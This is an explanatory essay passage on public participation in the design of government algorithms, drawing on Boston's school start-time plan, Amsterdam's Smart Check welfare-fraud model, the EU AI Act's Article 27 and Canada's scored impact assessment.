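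Companies mostly involved typical users (58%), and the most common methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing how easy a product was to use (41%). By the time such testing begins, someone has usually decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with users or other affected people. Only three used outsiders' views to check whether an objective set by management was worth pursuing. One had warned management about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said the company would "do a bit" if bad press threatened its numbers.

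The sample consisted largely of men in Britain, and most of it came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who already cared about it, in which case ordinary practice is probably worse than in this sample. Unlike a company, a city government answers to voters. But cities often buy their tools from companies, which may have fixed the objective before the city sees the product.

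### When consultation helps the planners

Asking people for their opinions without sharing power may do too little good, and may also do harm. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look fair. Many of the paper's examples come from older fields. Development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require a public workshop before they grant planning permission, but the experts who run it may ignore what people say.

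A company can consult people in one place and then sell its software everywhere. If the imagined city's supplier sold the tool to a neighbouring city, it could advertise the first city's consultation to people nobody had asked. Sloane and colleagues want developers to repeat the consultation in each new setting, budget for it, and treat participation as work, with consent and pay. Their paper is an argument with examples, so it can't show how often consultation merely makes a plan look better.

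Several of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited involvement. One admitted that "participatory" often means two hours, but thought two hours were better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues answer that this isn't always true, because a session can take up people's time for someone else's benefit, strengthen whoever already dominates the group, or replace something better.

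Limited input can still improve a design. Two hours with a man who has been shot might persuade the police department to stop counting his injuries against him. But the department would be wrong to say afterwards that residents had approved the tool, because it never asked for their approval. It could guard against this by publishing each request residents made and how it responded, including any refusals.

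### Boston's school start times

Boston staggers its school day so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. The start-time tool that failed there for lack of support came from a 2017 project by the school district and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). A program estimated the bus costs of any set of start times, then searched for sets that did well on several objectives at once. The district wanted fewer teenagers starting before 8 a.m., fewer young children going home late in the afternoon, and lower costs.

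The district surveyed families and staff before it chose a timetable. In early December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the reform, and the district published a new start time for each school. The share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from about three-quarters to 6%. But some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15 and sent children home in the early afternoon.

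Parents protested at once, and civil-rights groups objected on behalf of the poorer families whose working hours the designers had overlooked. The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after announcing it.

The algorithm had done well by its own measures, but families had been asked about their preferences in general and saw what the plan meant for their own children only after the vote. A parent can agree that teenagers need more sleep without agreeing to put a six-year-old on a bus before dawn. Showing families two or three complete timetables before the committee voted would have provoked the same anger while the district could still change the plan in response.

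The parents had no formal power to stop the plan, but they stopped it by protesting. Protest works best for people with free evenings and some confidence in dealing with officials. The teenagers who would have gained the extra sleep went back to their early starts, and nobody held a comparable protest for them. A potential offender in the imagined city would be in an even weaker position, because he would have to reveal his score to his neighbours in order to protest.

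### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted people earlier and more carefully. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening.

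The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. It also wanted the model to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and planned to save €2.4 million a year.

In the autumn of 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, to the lack of democratic control, and to the amount of personal data the city would process to find a few irregularities.

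The council called the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications that later went through the pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that it also used Smart Check to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when the city reclaims the money.

The city removed age and some other variables and went ahead with the model. Both critics and defenders of limited consultation can cite this response, because the council's advice made the model less objectionable, but the city did not accept the council's main conclusion that there should be no model.

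#### Choosing what counted as fair

City officials also chose how to measure fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
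| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, a non-Dutch applicant was 1.3 times as likely as a Dutch one to be wrongly flagged. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong has more reason to care about the third measure, on which the ratio was 1.7. The ratios differ because about 60% of the non-Dutch applications were recorded as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag. On the last measure, Dutch applicants did worse.

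The team tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigating counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigating. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, though the team had not tested for that.

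#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot used real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. This may have been partly because the cut-off was set too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

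The city disagrees with the journalists. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because it rests on detailed results that the city calculated for them from its own data. However, Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

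In early November, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it because he couldn't rule out discrimination. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

The project ended because of the pilot's results, not because the Participation Council had warned of bias 20 months earlier. Citizens did influence the design, and openresearch.amsterdam credits them with a crucial role. But if the model had passed its tests for bias, the city might well have kept it despite the council's objection to using so much personal data.

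The city deserves some of the credit because it set a condition for continuing and kept to it. It had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Stopping Smart Check sent applicants back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

#### What happened to the objectors

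In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The municipality said an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city council didn't mention Smart Check in its decision, although the city executive had proposed the abolition only weeks after that project ended.

A replacement council followed a year later. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets its rules. The city executive appoints the six to twelve members and must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. The city provides staff to help with research and drafting, which is an improvement for volunteers facing a team of analysts. Former members of the old council can't join. The city says this is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who opposed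 Smart Check as a member. The new council is in a poor position to refuse anything, because the government it criticises can abolish it.

### What the law requires

Amsterdam had a council to consult because Dutch welfare law requires cities to let benefit recipients advise on policy at an early stage. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains no such guarantee. Its Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

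The assessment has to cover:

- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation then sends the results to a regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. The article doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or require anyone to hear the people affected. An explanatory passage in the Act says only that organisations "could" involve representatives of those people, along with independent experts and civil society groups. A police department could therefore complete the assessment without consulting anyone outside the department.

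The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses covered by Article 27, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. A city that began a pilot like Smart Check today would have no duty under Article 27 to assess it.

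European data-protection law already requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned when they assess risky uses of personal data, but only "where appropriate". The separate rules for police data have no such requirement, so the people with most to fear from the city's tool would have the weakest claim to be heard.

The Act goes further for some police tools, banning them so that people don't have to object individually. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and other tools for predicting offending count as high-risk. The imagined city scores people by age, arrests and injuries, so lawyers could argue about whether the ban covers its tool. A man with a score would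 at least have a legal argument to take to court, which would help him more than taking part in a workshop.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, uses a scored questionnaire. It applies to federal departments, so it wouldn't cover a city's police. A department's answers about the decision, the data and the people affected produce an impact score, and its answers about safeguards produce a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the impact score falls by 15%. The final score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements.

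| | EU, Article 27 | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Written assessment of uses, risks and safeguards | Questionnaire with a score |
| Must the department hear affected people? | No | No, but consulting outsiders earns points |
| Publication | A summary, though not for police systems | The results |
| Who must approve the system? | Nobody outside the organisation | The department's top official at level three, a committee of ministers at level four |

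The Canadian approach is better at deciding who has to sign, but its points system creates an odd incentive. A system with 80% of the maximum impact score falls in the fourth level, which starts above 75% and requires ministers' approval. With enough mitigation points, it drops to the third level, which doesn't. The department earns points for consulting people, whatever they say, so a consultation that ended in unanimous opposition could in principle help a system avoid the ministers' scrutiny.

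### What outsiders can see

People can't object to a system they have never heard of, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check lists the kinds of data the model used, three impact assessments and the staff who checked its recommendations. It marks the system as out of use but still claims that the model identifies applications worth investigating better than an employee can. It doesn't mention that the Participation Council objected or explain why the city stopped.

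De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how much such an entry reveals. They studied Avola, a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules written from the law, so it doesn't predict anyone's behaviour. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two from the ombudsman's office, which handles residents' complaints about the municipality, and two from civil society organisations.

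The researchers used the register and other documents to map who controls what in the system and what information each controller gets back. Six of the participants then corrected the map in two three-hour workshops. The researchers used the corrected map for a safety analysis borrowed from industries such as aviation. In this method, analysts start from a loss, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits, and work out which missing or mistaken actions could allow it to happen.

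Each group noticed different gaps. The civil society staff added complaint channels that were missing from the register, and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. The municipal staff explained that the aldermen, the politicians who run the city's departments, approve or reject a system before its launch. The ombudsman's staff, who were more interested in what happened to the resident than in how the software worked, pointed out that the conversation between a resident and a caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

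The register's only entry for the rights assessment was "yes". When the researchers obtained the document, they found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights. But the answer to the question about how the municipality measured errors was that errors were too marginal to quantify. The aldermen rely on such assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. Even an official with full legal power to stop a tool can't use that power sensibly without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

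The same gap weakens complaints. If the municipality handles each one separately and never counts them, a fault that affects hundreds of people will look like hundreds of unrelated mistakes. De Troya and colleagues present this as a possible scenario, not something they observed. They also didn't involve any welfare recipients, caseworkers or developers, and they merged the participants' maps into one themselves. The study shows that outsiders can find what an official description leaves out within an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether the municipality then supplied the missing information.

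### Who should be able to refuse

Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, writes that participation can include heeding people's refusal. The power to refuse gives people something to bargain with. If the Participation Council could have blocked the pilot, Amsterdam would have had to persuade its members or offer them something they wanted. Their requests included benefits that kept up with the cost of living and less paperwork whenever a recipient's circumstances changed.

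Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought the group was too emotional. People whose income depends on the welfare office have good reason to be emotional about it. A better argument against a veto is that it lets one group decide for others who are also affected. In the imagined city, people with scores could block a tool that might have saved someone from being shot. Fifteen people also may not speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients.

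Officials can't rely on guesses about how much benefit recipients trust AI. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly, so an appeals process probably won't win over the people a city scores.

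A power to delay the project would avoid the worst of both problems. If a body representing the people affected objected, the project would stop until the elected council had debated the objection and voted in public. Possible victims would also have a say through that vote, and the objectors would know that someone other than the project's managers had considered their case. Voters can still outnumber an unpopular minority, so the delaying power can't replace legal limits on what the city may do to anyone with a score.

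Amsterdam involved its elected council too late. Members learned about Smart Check in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had rejected it and just before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the members instead of asking them to vote. They examined the model most closely in a technical session in March 2024, after Groot Wassink had already decided to stop it. In April they voted to accept that decision.

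The imagined city's council could vote before any pilot and set written conditions for ending it. It might cancel the tool if the rate of wrong flags in any district exceeds an agreed limit, or if the visits have not reduced violence after two years. Someone outside the police department should measure both, because the department will have staff and a budget that depend on the results. The contract with the supplier should also let the city leave without a large penalty, because a large one would make it hard for the council to cancel the tool.

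Refusing a tool leaves the old way of working in place, with whatever biases it has. The parents who rejected prediction in the child-welfare workshops understood this, and many of their ideas were for changing the system itself. De Zwart made a similar proposal for Amsterdam, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a tool could use much of the same data, and someone flagged by mistake would get a letter offering money they turned out not to qualify for.
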